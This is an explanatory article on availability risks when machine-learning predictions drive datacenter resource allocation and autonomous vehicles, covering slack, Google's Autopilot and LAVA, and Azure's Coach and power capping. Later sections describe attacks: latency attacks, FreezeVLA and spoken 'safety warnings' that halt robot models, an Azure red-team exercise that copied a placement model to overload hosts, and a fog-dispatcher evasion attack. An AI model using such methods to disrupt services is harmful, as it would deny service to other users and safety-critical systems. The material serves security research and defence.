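# Availability risks of machine learning in datacenter resource allocation and autonomous control systems

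## Why a late or missing prediction can be a safety failure

Software increasingly acts on machine-learning predictions immediately, without a person checking them first. In a cloud datacenter, a model may estimate how long a customer's workload will run, and a scheduler uses the estimate to choose a server. In an autonomous vehicle, a model finds the pedestrians and cars in each camera image, and the planning software steers and brakes accordingly. Availability risk is the risk that such a prediction comes late, never comes, or uses up resources the rest of the system needs, so that a service stops or a vehicle acts too late. Attackers can cause this, as can a crowded street, a software bug or a power cut.

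### Confidentiality, integrity, availability

Computer security sorts harms under three properties. US federal agencies use the definitions in *Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199* (2004), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Confidentiality means that only authorized people can see information. Integrity means that nobody improperly changes or destroys it. Availability means "timely and reliable access to and use of information". A medical record that a hospital can't open until tomorrow is confidential and intact, but unavailable to the doctor who needs it today.

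Agencies must also rate the potential damage from losing each property as low, moderate or high. The high rating covers loss of life, whether it results from a loss of availability, a leak or a forgery. Availability was therefore linked to safety before the current use of machine learning.

NIST (2025) later applied the three properties to predictive models in a taxonomy of attacks. A privacy attack (NIST's term for an attack on confidentiality) extracts training data or details of the model. An integrity attack makes the model produce predictions that suit the attacker, and an availability attack disrupts other users' access to the service. These definitions cover only deliberate interference, which is too narrow for engineering, because a vehicle that brakes late has the same problem whether the cause is a bug or an attack. For systems that act on predictions, a more useful definition of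 availability is that the system gives a usable answer within the time its users or its physical task require. Integrity then means that the outputs are correct and that nobody has manipulated them.

Researchers were slow to study availability attacks. *Hacking AI* (Lohn, 2020), a primer for policymakers, describes them as attacks that make a machine-learning component run slowly or not at all. It notes that they had been the least popular of the three kinds of attack, and it covers only the other two in detail. The literature has grown considerably since then. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao et al., 2026) surveys it and points out that an attacker can slow a model down without changing its answers. An operator who monitors only accuracy may therefore miss the attack.

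### Deadlines and slack

*Real-Time Computing*, a 1994 survey by Shin and Ramanathan, states that when a computer controls physical things, a computation is correct only if its logic is right and its result arrives in time. One of the survey's examples is antilock braking. A task reads the pressure on the brake pedal and the speed of each wheel, works out whether a wheel has locked, and moves the valves. If the right command reaches the valves too late, the car is likely to spin.

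A result's deadline is the time by which it must arrive to be useful. Shin and Ramanathan call a deadline hard if missing it can be catastrophic, firm if a late result is useless but has little other consequence, and soft if a late result only loses value as time passes. They also explain that deadlines come from the application, not the computer. In their air-defence example, the system must destroy an incoming missile within 15 seconds of detecting it. This leaves 0.2 seconds to identify the missile, which is divided among the smaller tasks within identification. Similarly, the deadline for a vehicle's camera model depends on the distance to whatever is in the road and the time that planning and braking will take.

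Sometimes a late result is worse than none. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Real-Time Systems* explains that the late computation also ties up resources another computation could have used. For example, a perception system that is still processing an old camera frame may start late on the new one, delaying later frames too.

Engineers measure the margin as slack, the time left between a result's completion and its deadline. In the notation of Gu and colleagues, a job with deadline *d* and completion time *f* has slack

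S = d − f

and its tardiness is max(0, f − d). Suppose a frame is due 50 milliseconds after capture. If the model finishes after 35 milliseconds, the slack is 15 milliseconds. If it finishes after 70, the slack is −20 and the tardiness is 20. So the size of a slowdown tells an operator little until the slack is known too. A model that takes five times as long and still meets its deadline has done no operational harm, Gu and colleagues note, while a model that takes 1.5 times as long and misses it may cause a catastrophe.

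### A vehicle waiting for a camera frame

The studies in Gu and colleagues' survey use deadlines of 30, 33 or 50 milliseconds for vehicle perception. Gu and colleagues warn against treating any of these as a universal limit, since the acceptable delay depends on speed, sensor rate, braking distance, system design and control policy. The distance a vehicle travels during a delay, however, is simple to calculate.

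Take a car moving at 20 metres per second, which is 72 km/h. Until it reacts, it covers a distance equal to its speed multiplied by the delay:

- a delay of 0.1 seconds costs 20 × 0.1 = 2 metres of road
- a delay of 1 second costs 20 × 1 = 20 metres

The extra distance a car travels during a delay matters if the car has too little room to spare. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking hard on a dry road, at 8 metres per second squared, needs 20² ÷ (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop once the brakes engage. If a pedestrian is 30 metres ahead, a car with an extra delay of 0.1 seconds stops after 27 metres, 3 metres short of the pedestrian. With an extra delay of 1 second, the car has only 10 metres left in which to brake and hits the pedestrian at about 15.5 metres per second (56 km/h), even if the model recognised the pedestrian correctly.

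A single late frame matters much less. At 30 frames per second, a new image arrives about every 33 milliseconds, and the car moves roughly 0.7 metres in that time. Few collisions will depend on so short a distance. Over thirty missed frames in a row, the car travels the full 20 metres, which is a good reason to follow Gu and colleagues' advice and report the longest run of missed deadlines as well as the share of frames that miss.

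The arithmetic also assumes that the car carries on at full speed while it waits. A well-designed car has a fallback for when a prediction is late, missing or not trusted. It might briefly rely on the objects it saw in the last good frame, slow down, or stop. Gu and colleagues treat the fallback as one of the conditions that determine what a delay leads to, so the same delay can end in a collision in one vehicle and a safe stop in another. Stopping is still a loss of availability, and it may be unsafe in a fast lane of a motorway.

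Redundant sensors also help. Lohn describes a car whose camera system misreads a stop sign but which stops anyway because its laser or radar detects crossing traffic. The same redundancy could protect against a late camera result if the radar data does not have to wait for the delayed stage.

### A scheduler choosing a host

In datacenters, the problem develops more slowly. A cloud provider rents out virtual machines (VMs), which are software-defined computers, and many of them share one physical server, called the host. A scheduler picks a host for each new VM. *LAVA* (Ling, Worah and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google's scheduler uses a model that predicts how long each VM will run. The scheduler first finds the hosts with enough room, then scores them based partly on the predicted lifetime. Microsoft also uses machine learning to run its Azure cloud, and *Toward ML-centric cloud platforms*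 (2020) draws on that experience.

Nobody gets hurt if a prediction in Google's datacenter scheduler takes slightly longer than usual. The median prediction takes 9 microseconds because the engineers built the model into the scheduler program. An earlier system by another team ran its models on separate servers and stored past predictions to use if those servers became unreachable. This fallback is quite different from an autonomous car's, which is to pull over.

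Wrong predictions do more harm here than slow ones. Ling and colleagues consider a model with a 1% chance of mistaking a VM that will run for months for a short-lived one. If the scheduler puts 70 supposedly short-lived VMs on a host over time, the chance that at least one is really long-lived is 1 − 0.99⁷⁰, or just over 50%. The host cannot empty until that VM exits. Google wants empty hosts because the largest VMs need them and engineers can install security updates on them without disturbing anyone. Keeping a host occupied this way reduces efficiency but doesn't cause an outage, and Google's scheduler repeats its predictions as VMs age to correct mistakes.

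Google trains a single model for its whole global fleet, and this scale makes the arrangement relevant to safety. Ling and colleagues found that separate models for separate pools of machines were harder to maintain and no more accurate, so the choice is reasonable. But if testing misses a systematic error in that one model, the error can affect a great many otherwise unrelated customers.

### Who depends on the cloud

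Some datacenter customers do work on which people's safety depends. Two outages in the autumn of 2026 show the range of services that can be affected, although neither began with a placement model. A power failure set off the first, and a Windows defect contributed to the second. In October, the failure of part of a Google Cloud site in London disrupted card payments, banking apps and court video systems, according to CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026). In November, Microsoft's email and office services went down in many countries, and Canadian hospitals, transit operators and governments lost email. British police forces could not receive crime reports online, and a pharmacists' association warned of delays to prescriptions, according to Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud*. A driverless car that calls a remote operator when it gets stuck also depends on the servers that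 carry the call.

The outages had no known attacker, but they could interest one. Marcus Rogers, who directs a cyber forensics laboratory at Purdue, argued in the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026) that if small human errors can bring such systems down so easily, a targeted attack should be able to do so even more easily. That does not quite follow, since an accident may depend on a coincidence that an attacker cannot arrange, but it does justify considering faults and attacks together.

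Most cloud slowdowns harm nobody physically. A film buffers, or a report due at noon is ready at two. Even in the November outage, the Indian airline IndiGo lost email support but its flights continued as normal, and the British police still had telephones and asked people with urgent matters to call. A bad placement decision could injure a patient, but only if it exhausts capacity that the provider cannot replace in time, the shortage affects the hospital's service, and the hospital has no other way of doing the job.

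The safety concern depends on what relies on the service. NIST applies similar logic in FIPS 199, where a system gets the highest rating of any kind of information it handles. By that reasoning, an allocation model that places VMs for both a video game and an ambulance dispatch system should be handled with the care the dispatch system requires. But a provider may not know which VM runs which system.

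### Three routes to unavailability

A prediction component can take a service down in three ways, and they call for different defences.

The model can run too slowly. Many models do more computation on some inputs than on others, so a busy street scene may take longer to process than an empty one. In a latency attack, an attacker supplies an input that makes the model use more time, computation or energy. Researchers express the effect as an amplification factor, which is the amount used on that input divided by the amount used on a comparable harmless one.

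A prediction can also arrive on time but be wrong, and relying on it can exhaust a resource. Cloud providers often oversubscribe a host, promising its VMs more capacity than it has, because customers rarely use everything at once. Ling and colleagues mention that some of Google's VM types share unused capacity in this way, so the combined size of the VMs on a host may occasionally exceed that of the physical machine. If a provider relies on a demand forecast that is too low, the host runs short and its VMs slow down or fail. The loss of integrity in the forecast has then caused a loss of availability. A timer on the model would not catch this failure, because the forecast arrived on time.

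Finally, the output may never arrive, most simply because nobody can reach the model server. Output can also be withheld in robots that turn camera images directly into movements. Gu and colleagues describe FreezeVLA, an attack in which a single altered image makes the robot's model stop acting and ignore later instructions. It succeeded 76.2% of the time on average across three models. In another attack, short phrases that sound like safety warnings, played into a robot's audio channel, made it halt in up to 98.3% of attempts. Gu and colleagues call this denial of action and distinguish it from latency attacks because nobody has shown that the model does any extra computation. The second attack triggers the robot's own protective stop, so a fallback can itself be the attacker's goal.

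These attacks don't require flooding, the older and better-known way of denying service. In a flooding attack, the attacker sends more traffic than a network or server can take, and operators respond with rate limits, filters and spare capacity. A latency attack instead increases the work each request takes. If a server can handle 100 ordinary requests a second, a flood has to exceed 100, but with an amplification factor of 50, two requests a second use up the whole capacity. If those two are of normal size and properly formed, filters that count requests or measure their length will probably let them through. Gu and colleagues compare this to older attacks on hash tables, where a few carefully chosen entries turn a fast lookup into a slow one. The usual defences against flooding are even less useful in a car, because the camera delivers its 30 frames a second whatever is in front of it.

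## How datacenters allocate machines by prediction

Suppose a customer asks Microsoft's Azure cloud for a VM with 8 processor cores and 32 GB of memory. The simplest safe choice is a host with that much free capacity, but reserving the full amount for every VM would leave much of Azure's hardware idle. Customers size their VMs for their busiest moments, or take the nearest size on offer, which may have 8 cores when they need 6. *Coach* (Reidys, Zardoshti and colleagues, 2025) studied two weeks of records from over a million Azure VMs and found that most used less than half of their processor capacity on average.

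A provider can sell some of this unused allocation to other customers if it can predict how much each VM will need. The predictions start when the request arrives, and a scheduler uses them to choose a host. Once the VM is running, software on the host watches for shortages and corrects them.

### What a provider predicts

Providers generally don't inspect what runs inside a customer's VM. They base their predictions on telemetry, the measurements that hosts record automatically, and on details known at the time of the request, such as the VM's size, the day of the week and the customer's past use. The customer's history makes predictions much more precise. Reidys and colleagues compared new VMs with earlier ones of the same configuration and found that, for the median VM, the earlier VMs' peak memory use varied by nearly 100 percentage points. When they compared only VMs that also belonged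 to the same customer subscription, the spread fell to 31 points.

Microsoft has used the regularity of VM behaviour for years. *Resource Central* (Cortez, Bonde and colleagues, 2017) reported that several kinds of VM behaviour stay fairly consistent from one VM to the next. The system it describes, also called Resource Central, collects telemetry, trains models in the background and provides predictions when the scheduler or other management software requests them. In tests that replayed real VM records, scheduling with these predictions increased utilization and kept hosts from running out of physical resources. Azure's later systems for power and memory build on Resource Central.

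Providers predict four main quantities, and each can be wrong in either direction:

| Prediction | What it helps decide | If it is too low | If it is too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak use of cores and memory | How many VMs share a host | VMs wait for cores, or run short of memory and slow down or crash | Capacity stays idle |
| Lifetime | Which VMs share a host | One VM keeps a host occupied after the others have gone | VMs leave early and open gaps that the scheduler didn't plan for |
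| Criticality | Which VMs slow down first when power is short | An important service slows down | Too few VMs can slow down, so the whole server may have to |
| Power draw | How many servers share a power supply | Servers have to slow down often, and in the worst case lose power | The provider builds new datacenters sooner than it needs to |

Except for lifetime, overestimating a predicted quantity mostly costs money, while underestimating it can reduce availability. Designers therefore lean towards overestimates. For example, Coach doesn't oversubscribe VMs it has too little data about.

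### Autopilot and limits on memory

Google's internal services run in containers, which need fewer resources than VMs because they share the host's operating system. Each container has a limit on the cores and memory it may use. Engineers used to set these limits by hand and asked for more than they needed. *Autopilot* (Rzadca, Findeisen et al., 2020) describes the program Google built to set the limits automatically.

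Autopilot summarises each job's resource use every five minutes. The simpler of its two methods calculates a statistic from recent use, giving older measurements less weight. A processor measurement loses half its weight after 12 hours and a memory measurement after 48. The memory limit starts from the 98th percentile of use for most large jobs, and from the recent maximum for jobs that tolerate failure poorly. Autopilot then adds a margin of 10–15%. It can be less strict about processor limits, because a container that is short of processor time slows down, while one that exceeds its memory limit may be killed.

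The machine-learning method tries every candidate limit *L* and chooses the one with the lowest cost:

cost(L) = wₒ·o(L) + wᵤ·u(L) + w_Δ·Δ(L)

Here o(L) counts the recent measurements above the limit, u(L) counts those below it, and Δ(L) is 1 if the limit would change and 0 if it would stay the same. The weights reflect how much Google wants to avoid delayed users, idle machines and disruption. Changing a limit is disruptive because a container may no longer fit on its machine. Autopilot runs many versions of this model side by side, which use different margins and discount old measurements at different rates. For each job, it picks the version that would have worked best recently.

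By 2020, jobs under Autopilot accounted for over 48% of the resources used across Google's fleet. On average, they left 23% of their memory allocation unused, compared with 60% for jobs with strictly enforced manual limits and 46% for jobs with manual limits that Google enforces only when a machine runs short of memory. Autopilot also cut the number of jobs severely affected by out-of-memory kills by a factor of ten.

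Tighter limits led to fewer kills, possibly because people rarely revisit a limit once they have set it. In a sample of 10,000 manually managed jobs, Rzadca and colleagues counted only 334 changes in a month. In one incident, a new software release leaked memory and alarms began at about 17:30, but the engineer on call didn't manage to raise the limit until 19:30. Autopilot would probably have raised it before the job failed.

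The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, since teams chose whether to use Autopilot. Rzadca and colleagues therefore also followed 500 jobs that switched to it. Unused memory fell from 75% to 20%. Added up across all the jobs over a month, the number of days on which a job had at least one kill fell from 348 to 48. This sample leaves out any job whose switch failed, but they report that few switches failed.

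Google designed Autopilot to allow occasional kills because its jobs usually consist of many identical copies, and if one dies, the others take over its traffic. A cloud provider can't tolerate as many errors with its customers' VMs. A small clinic, for example, might run its only database on a single VM, with no other copy to take over if that VM fails.

### Predicting the peak of a whole machine

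Even perfect limits would leave capacity unused, because the programs on a machine don't all peak at the same moment. In *Take it to the Limit*, Bashir, Deng and colleagues (2021) added up the peaks of the tasks on Google's machines. At the median, the sum was almost 50% higher than the machines' actual peak, so they proposed predicting the peak of the whole machine.

The researchers judged a predictor by comparing it with the "peak oracle", the highest total use that the tasks already on a machine will reach. Engineers can calculate the oracle only afterwards, from recorded data. A prediction lower than the oracle is a violation.

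Most violations do no harm. A violation leads to a shortage only if the scheduler places a new task on the machine while the prediction is too low, the task's limit exceeds the capacity that is really left, and enough tasks then demand their share at the same time. But more violations create more chances for a shortage. Across 10,795 machines, each additional percentage point in the violation rate was associated with a 14.1% rise in tail waiting time (here, the time a program waits for a processor in the worst 1% of cases). Individual machines varied a lot around this trend, and the rank correlation between violation rate and tail waiting time was only 0.42.

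The predictor that Google tested in production makes two estimates and uses the higher one. The first is the average plus three standard deviations of the machine's total use over the last ten hours. The second is the sum of each task's 80th-percentile use. A new task counts at its full limit for its first two hours because it has no history. Each machine makes its own predictions, partly so that the failure of a shared prediction service can't bring down a whole cluster.

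The trial ran for a month on about 24,000 machines. Half used the new predictor, and the other half kept Google's existing rule, which assumes that tasks will use a fixed fraction of their limits. Compared with no oversubscription, the existing rule made more than 10% extra processor capacity usable and the new predictor more than 16%. The paper's headline figure of 10–16% covers both methods, so the new predictor added about 6 percentage points. Waiting times also fell slightly, because the busiest machines were less heavily loaded.

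### Forty virtual machines on one host

An example shows what can go wrong with this kind of prediction. Suppose a 96-core host runs 40 VMs, each using 2 cores on average with a standard deviation of 1. The expected total is 80 cores, which leaves 16 to spare.

The risk of overload depends on how much the total varies. For *n* VMs with standard deviation σ and correlation ρ between each pair, the variance of the total is

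nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²

If the VMs are independent, ρ is 0 and the variance is 40. The standard deviation is then about 6.3 cores, so the host overloads only when demand is at least 2.5 standard deviations above average. Under a normal approximation, the probability of this at any moment is about 0.6%.

If the correlation is 0.1, which is too weak to notice on a graph of two VMs, the second term becomes 40 × 39 × 0.1 = 156. This raises the variance to 196 and the standard deviation to 14. The spare 16 cores then cover only 1.14 standard deviations, and the probability of overload rises to about 13%. In a fleet of 1,000 such hosts, the expected number overloaded at any moment rises from about 6 to more than 120. To return to the original risk, the provider would have to run 33 VMs on each host instead of 40.

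An error in the predicted average also matters. If the VMs are independent but use an average of 2.2 cores each instead of the predicted 2, the risk is about 10%.

Correlation can arise when shops get busy on the same days. Bashir and colleagues note that the usage of tasks in one job may also rise and fall together because a load balancer splits traffic between them. A predictor that measures a machine's total usage, as theirs does, picks up any correlation that appeared in the last ten hours. It will miss one that hasn't appeared yet, for example if another datacenter fails and its traffic suddenly moves to every VM on the host. The percentages here are only rough, since the normal approximation can be poor for rare events.

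### Sharing electrical power

Servers rarely all draw their maximum power at once, so a provider can connect more of them to a power supply than the supply could support at full load. If they draw too much, a circuit breaker trips and they all lose power. To prevent this, Azure slows the processors when the draw approaches the limit. This is called power capping.

Slowing a whole server affects every VM on it, including the ones people are waiting for. Kumbhare, Azimi and colleagues (2021), in *Prediction-Based Power Oversubscription in Cloud Platforms*, designed a system for Azure that slows the less important VMs first:

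1. When a request arrives, the scheduler asks Resource Central whether the VM is likely to be performance-critical and how heavily it will use its processors.
2. The scheduler spreads the expected load across groups of servers that share a power budget. It also mixes critical and non-critical VMs on each server, so that every server has something it can slow down.
3. A manager program checks the power draw of each group every 200 milliseconds. If the draw gets close to the budget, the servers slow the cores that run non-critical VMs.
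4. If this isn't enough, the hardware slows all the cores.

The last step doesn't depend on a prediction. It usually takes less than two seconds, and the breakers can tolerate a large overdraw for that long. A wrong prediction of criticality therefore slows service, but the hardware still prevents a blackout.

In a test on one server, Kumbhare and colleagues capped power at 230 watts for a workload that would otherwise have drawn well over 250. Slowing the whole server lengthened the 95th-percentile response time of a transaction system by 18%. With their new method, the response time hardly changed, but a batch job on the same server took 28% longer. With a 210-watt cap, the new method could no longer protect the transaction system. The researchers estimated that Azure could double its power oversubscription from 6% to 12%, which would save $75.5 million in capital costs at each 128-megawatt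 site.

The system's weak point is how it decides which VMs are critical. Kumbhare and colleagues treat a VM as critical if people interact with it, which they infer from a daily rhythm in its processor use. When their model is confident, it finds 99% of the VMs labeled as user-facing, but those labels also come from the daily rhythm. A program that monitors fire alarms has about the same load at noon and midnight, so it could look like a batch job. As a safeguard, the scheduler assumes that a VM is critical and will use its processors fully if the model's confidence is below 60%. A provider can also treat every outside customer's VMs as critical, although this reduces the saving to $28.1 million per site.

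### Coach: sharing memory by time of day

Memory is harder to share than processor time. A host can switch a core from one VM to another almost instantly, but to reassign memory that is in use, it must first copy the contents elsewhere, usually to a much slower disk. But Reidys and colleagues calculated that if Azure oversubscribed only its processors, memory would become the most common obstacle to fitting more VMs on a server.

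Coach exploits differences in when VMs are busy. For each new VM, a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) predicts how much of each resource the VM will use in each of the day's six four-hour windows. Coach then reserves enough memory for the VM to cover its predicted use 95% of the time. Any memory the VM needs beyond that comes from a pool shared by all the oversubscribed VMs on the host.

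Say the customer's 32 GB VM from the start of this section is A, and another 32 GB VM on the same host is B. To keep the arithmetic short, the day has three windows here, and the figures are invented:

| Memory in GB | Night | Day | Evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's predicted peak | 8 | 28 | 20 |
| B's predicted peak | 24 | 14 | 18 |
| A's need beyond its guaranteed 16 | 0 | 12 | 4 |
| B's need beyond its guaranteed 12 | 12 | 2 | 6 |
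| Needed from the shared pool | 12 | 14 | 10 |

The pool has to cover only the time window when the two VMs' combined need is highest, so it needs 14 GB. With the 28 GB of guaranteed memory, the VMs take up 42 GB, although their owners pay for 64 GB. Without the time windows, the pool would have to cover both VMs' largest needs at once, and the total would be 52 GB.

But suppose B's owner moves a nightly job to the daytime, so that B also needs 24 GB by day. Together, the two VMs now need 24 GB from a pool of 14 GB. The host is 10 GB short and starts moving memory to disk, which slows both VMs. A's owner has changed nothing and has no way of knowing why A slowed down.

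Coach therefore keeps checking after it has placed a VM. Every 20 seconds, software on the host measures memory and processor use. A moving average predicts use over the next 20 seconds, and a small neural network predicts it over the next five minutes. If Coach predicts a shortage, it first moves memory that no VM has touched recently to disk, and then adds any unallocated memory on the server to the pool. As a last resort, it shuts down low-priority VMs or moves a running VM to another host (live migration).

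Reidys and colleagues tested these responses by running a video-conferencing VM that used more memory than predicted, alongside two memory-sensitive VMs. Clearing out untouched memory solved the first shortage but not the second, because too little of it was left. Adding memory to the pool resolved the second shortage quickly. Migration took longer because the memory wasn't free until the VM had finished moving. With no response, the sensitive VMs ran up to 4.3 times slower, and when Coach acted early the slowdown was at most 1.3 times. But adding memory to the pool requires unallocated memory on the server, and a provider that packs its hosts more tightly will have less of it.

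In normal operation, Coach increased tail latency (the response time that 99% of requests stay under) by only 2% to 10% for four workloads that need fast responses. When Reidys and colleagues made the guaranteed part of memory 1 GB too small, the worst affected workload became 1.8 times slower. Such errors should be uncommon, since in simulations Coach allocated too little memory to 1–2% of VMs and too little processor capacity to 3–8%.

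The paper's main result is that Azure could host up to 26% more VMs with Coach. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's own simulations, in which a simpler method with one fixed rate per VM added 22% to capacity and Coach added a further 16%, for a total of roughly 40%. Both figures are projections. Full deployment takes years, so the performance tests ran on a single server and the capacity figures come from simulation. Microsoft began with processors and power, and planned to add resources such as memory as its confidence grew.

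### LAVA: predicting when a machine will be empty

Google uses its lifetime predictions differently, to empty whole hosts for large VMs and maintenance. Short-lived VMs hardly matter for this. Ling and colleagues report that 88% of VMs at Google last less than an hour, but that VMs lasting an hour or more use 98% of the resources.

VMs that look identical at the start can have very different lifetimes, which makes their lifetimes hard to predict. In one group, a new VM was expected to last 0.2 days, but one still running after a day was expected to run for another 4 days, and one still running after a week for another 10. The expected remaining time rose because most of the short-lived VMs had already ended. A single prediction at the start can't capture this, so Google's model takes the VM's age as an input and predicts again while the VM is running. In tests, the model's F1 score (which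 penalises both misses and false alarms) for identifying VMs that would last more than a week was 0.8 at the start and rose above 0.9 once a VM had run for about 40% of its life.

The paper presents three algorithms that use these predictions. Only one, NILAS, runs across Google's fleet, and so far it covers one family of VMs. NILAS uses fresh predictions for all the VMs on each host to estimate when the host will become empty. It then gives priority to hosts that a new VM would not keep occupied for longer. For example, if a host should be empty at 14:00 and the new VM will probably finish at 15:10, placing the VM there would keep the host occupied for another 70 minutes, so NILAS ranks hosts with a shorter delay higher.

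Under NILAS, a host may never empty if its VMs run longer than predicted. When a VM overruns, NILAS moves the host's estimated empty time later and becomes more likely to place other long-lived VMs there, some of which may also overrun.

The second algorithm, LAVA, avoids this by restricting which VMs can fill the gaps in a host that is more than 90% full. It adds only VMs predicted to last about a tenth as long as the host's original ones. If the original VMs should last up to 100 hours, for example, the new ones should last 10 hours or less. Even if a new VM runs for several times its predicted lifetime, it will probably finish before the original ones. If the host still isn't empty when it should be, LAVA moves it to a longer lifetime class. The third algorithm, LARS, decides the order in which to move VMs off a host that engineers want to clear. It starts with the VMs predicted to last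 longest, since some of the others will finish on their own in the meantime.

| Algorithm | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NILAS | Production trials in five pools of machines | Share of empty hosts up by 2.3 to 9.2 percentage points |
| NILAS | Fleet-wide, for one VM family | Share of empty hosts up by about 4 points |
| LAVA | Simulation of 24 pools | Up by 6.5 points, compared with 6.1 for NILAS |
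| LARS | Simulation with perfect lifetime predictions | About 4.5% fewer live migrations |

One point is worth about 1% of a cluster's capacity, so these are large gains for Google. LAVA's added benefit over NILAS is small and hasn't been confirmed in production. LARS would probably perform worse with real predictions.

A wrong prediction is less dangerous in NILAS than in Coach. Google's scheduler, Borg, ranks the hosts that have enough room by a list of goals in order of importance, such as spreading a customer's VMs so that one failure can't affect them all. NILAS only breaks ties that remain near the end of the list, so a bad lifetime prediction can waste a host but can't override the more important goals. In Coach, the prediction determines how much physical memory backs the VM.

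### Why the models are simple

None of these systems uses a large neural network to decide placement. Ling and colleagues write that Google's production teams would accept only interpretable models. The researchers first tried a lookup table of survival curves, which was easy to understand but not accurate enough, and then settled on decision trees. Rzadca and colleagues built Autopilot from many simple models because job owners must be able to get an explanation of the limits it sets. Earlier versions of Coach used more complex algorithms, but Reidys and colleagues replaced them with ideas such as time windows, which operators can understand when troubleshooting.

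A practical reason for this is that when a host runs out of memory, the engineer on call has to work out whether the prediction was wrong, the customer's software has a leak or the monitoring has failed. This can be difficult even with simple models. One team at Google blamed Autopilot for its out-of-memory kills for several weeks before finding a bug in its own code.

Ling and colleagues also give reliability as a reason for building the lifetime model into Borg. If the model had run on separate servers, Borg would have depended on servers that it also had to allocate. A new version of the model goes through the same gradual release as any other change to the code, starting with a small number of machines. Engineers monitor how long each scheduling pass takes and how often the lifetime prediction decides the outcome. In one of the first deployments, this monitoring revealed that Borg was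 calling the model incorrectly, a fault that no test of the model's accuracy would have found.

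## Attacks on the models that allocate resources

Allocation models make mistakes because customers are hard to predict, but a customer can also mislead a model on purpose. Microsoft tried this on one of its own services. Hyrum Anderson, then an architect in the Azure group responsible for trustworthy machine learning, presented the lessons at a security conference in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021).

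### The Azure exercise

An internal Azure service let users request containers or VMs through a web portal, and a machine-learning model chose a physical machine for each one. A red team (a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission) set out to disrupt the service. The fullest account is Dark Reading's *Microsoft Says It's Time to Attack Your Machine-Learning Models* (2021).

The team began with a working username and password, assuming a real attacker could get these by phishing or from an employee who reuses a password. They then found that anyone could read the model's training data and key parts of the process that collected it. Read-only access to the data was enough for them to train their own model.

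Anderson described the result as a "poor man's" copy, probably not identical to the real model. An approximate copy was enough because the team only had to find some requests that would lead the real model to put too much on one host, and two models trained on the same data tend to share their largest errors even if they disagree on borderline cases. The copy also let the team search for these requests in private. They didn't know how closely Microsoft monitored the real service, so any experiment on it might have exposed the team.

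To carry out the attack, the team logged in through a different account and submitted the requests they had found, which would oversubscribe a host. The new containers could then run programs that used a lot of processor time and memory, leaving the host's other containers short of both.

Suppose a host has 32 cores, and its existing containers use 20. An attacker requests ten containers that may use up to 4 cores each, but the model predicts each will use only 1. The expected total is 30 cores, so the host appears to have room. If all ten use their full 4 cores, total demand is 20 + 40 = 60 cores. If the host divides its cores in proportion to demand, the existing containers get 32/60 of what they need, which is fewer than 11 cores instead of 20. The earlier overload calculation for a 96-core host treated demand as random, but an attacker can make every container peak at once.

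The exercise compromised the integrity of a prediction, which caused a loss of availability for other users. AVID's *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption* (2023), an entry in a public database of AI vulnerabilities, lists the exercise under software vulnerabilities, information leaks and adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model err), so someone searching for availability attacks could easily miss it.

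MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes the exercise differently from Dark Reading in its entry AML.CS0010. In MITRE's version, the team found and copied both the model file and the training data. They used the real model to design misleading requests, checked them against the production system and then replayed them to achieve their goal. An attacker with the real model is in a much stronger position than one with a rough copy. The two accounts also differ on how far the team went. Anderson told his audience what the resource-hungry programs "could" and "would" do, while MITRE records a success. Neither account includes a measurement of how much the other containers slowed down.

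The exercise is good evidence that someone with an employee's access can attack a working allocation model, but it doesn't show how much damage they could do. Anderson recommended protecting the data and the model, and adding sanity checks so that the model can't overcommit a machine. His main lesson was the conventional one that access control and permissions matter most. Stricter permissions on the training data would have forced the team to study the model from the outside.

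### Sending heavy tasks to weak machines

Fog computing puts small servers close to the devices that use them, which shortens delays, but these servers have less computing power and energy than those in a cloud datacenter. In *Mitigating Evasion Attacks in Fog Computing Resource Provisioning Through Proactive Hardening*, Salmi and Bogucka (2026) simulated an attack on a program that assigns tasks to virtual machines in a fog network.

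The program, called a dispatcher, describes each task with five numbers: processor work, read and write operations, amount of data to send, tolerable delay and tolerable rate of transmission errors. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the tasks into groups. Each group has a centre, which is the average of its tasks, and a VM with suitable capacity. A new task joins the group with the nearest centre. If new tasks no longer fit the groups well, the dispatcher recalculates the groups from both old and new tasks.

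Leaving out some weights, a task's completion time on its VM is

t = processor work ÷ processor speed + read/write operations ÷ read/write speed + data size ÷ link speed

and it must not exceed the delay the task can tolerate. Suppose two neighbouring groups differ only in processor work, with centres at 0.50 and 0.60 on a normalised scale. The boundary between them is at 0.55. A task at 0.56 goes to the stronger VM, finishes in 0.4 seconds and meets its limit of 0.5. If an attacker changes the task's description to 0.54, the dispatcher sends it to the weaker VM. The work is the same as before, but it now takes perhaps 0.6 seconds and finishes too late.

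The simulated attack has three phases:

1. The attacker sends fake requests and notes which group each one joins. If two nearly identical requests join different groups, a boundary runs between them.
2. The attacker slightly alters the descriptions of genuine tasks, so that demanding tasks cross a boundary and go to weaker VMs.
3. The dispatcher includes the altered tasks when it next recalculates the groups, so the groups themselves shift.

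Salmi and Bogucka ran the simulation with batches of 100 to 1,000 tasks. They counted a task as dropped if it finished late or suffered more transmission errors than it could tolerate. Without an attack, the dispatcher used about 71% of the VMs' capacity and dropped 6% of tasks. Under attack, utilization reached 100% and the share of dropped tasks rose to 38%. They then used adversarial training, in which the dispatcher learns from slightly altered tasks labelled with their correct groups. This brought the share of dropped tasks back to 6%.

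The attack's stated aim was to make the system drop critical workloads, but the 38% covers all tasks, and Salmi and Bogucka don't report critical ones separately. They acknowledge that their data helped the attacker, because the tasks were spread evenly and the groups lay close together. The hardening used the same optimization method as the attack, so it may work less well against an attacker who uses a different one. Even without an attack, the dispatcher dropped 45% of tasks when Salmi and Bogucka tuned it to use 90% of capacity.

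The attacker in this study must be able to see which group each request joins and to alter the descriptions of other users' tasks, but doesn't need the training data or the model file. The ability to alter descriptions is a lot to assume, because someone who can rewrite a task on its way to the dispatcher could probably just delay or delete it.

Salmi and Bogucka also describe earlier work in which attackers manipulated an allocation model to get their VM onto the same host as a chosen victim's. The attackers first worked out how the model made its decisions, then disguised their own programs' resource use. With this method, someone carrying out an attack like the Azure exercise could choose whose service to disrupt.

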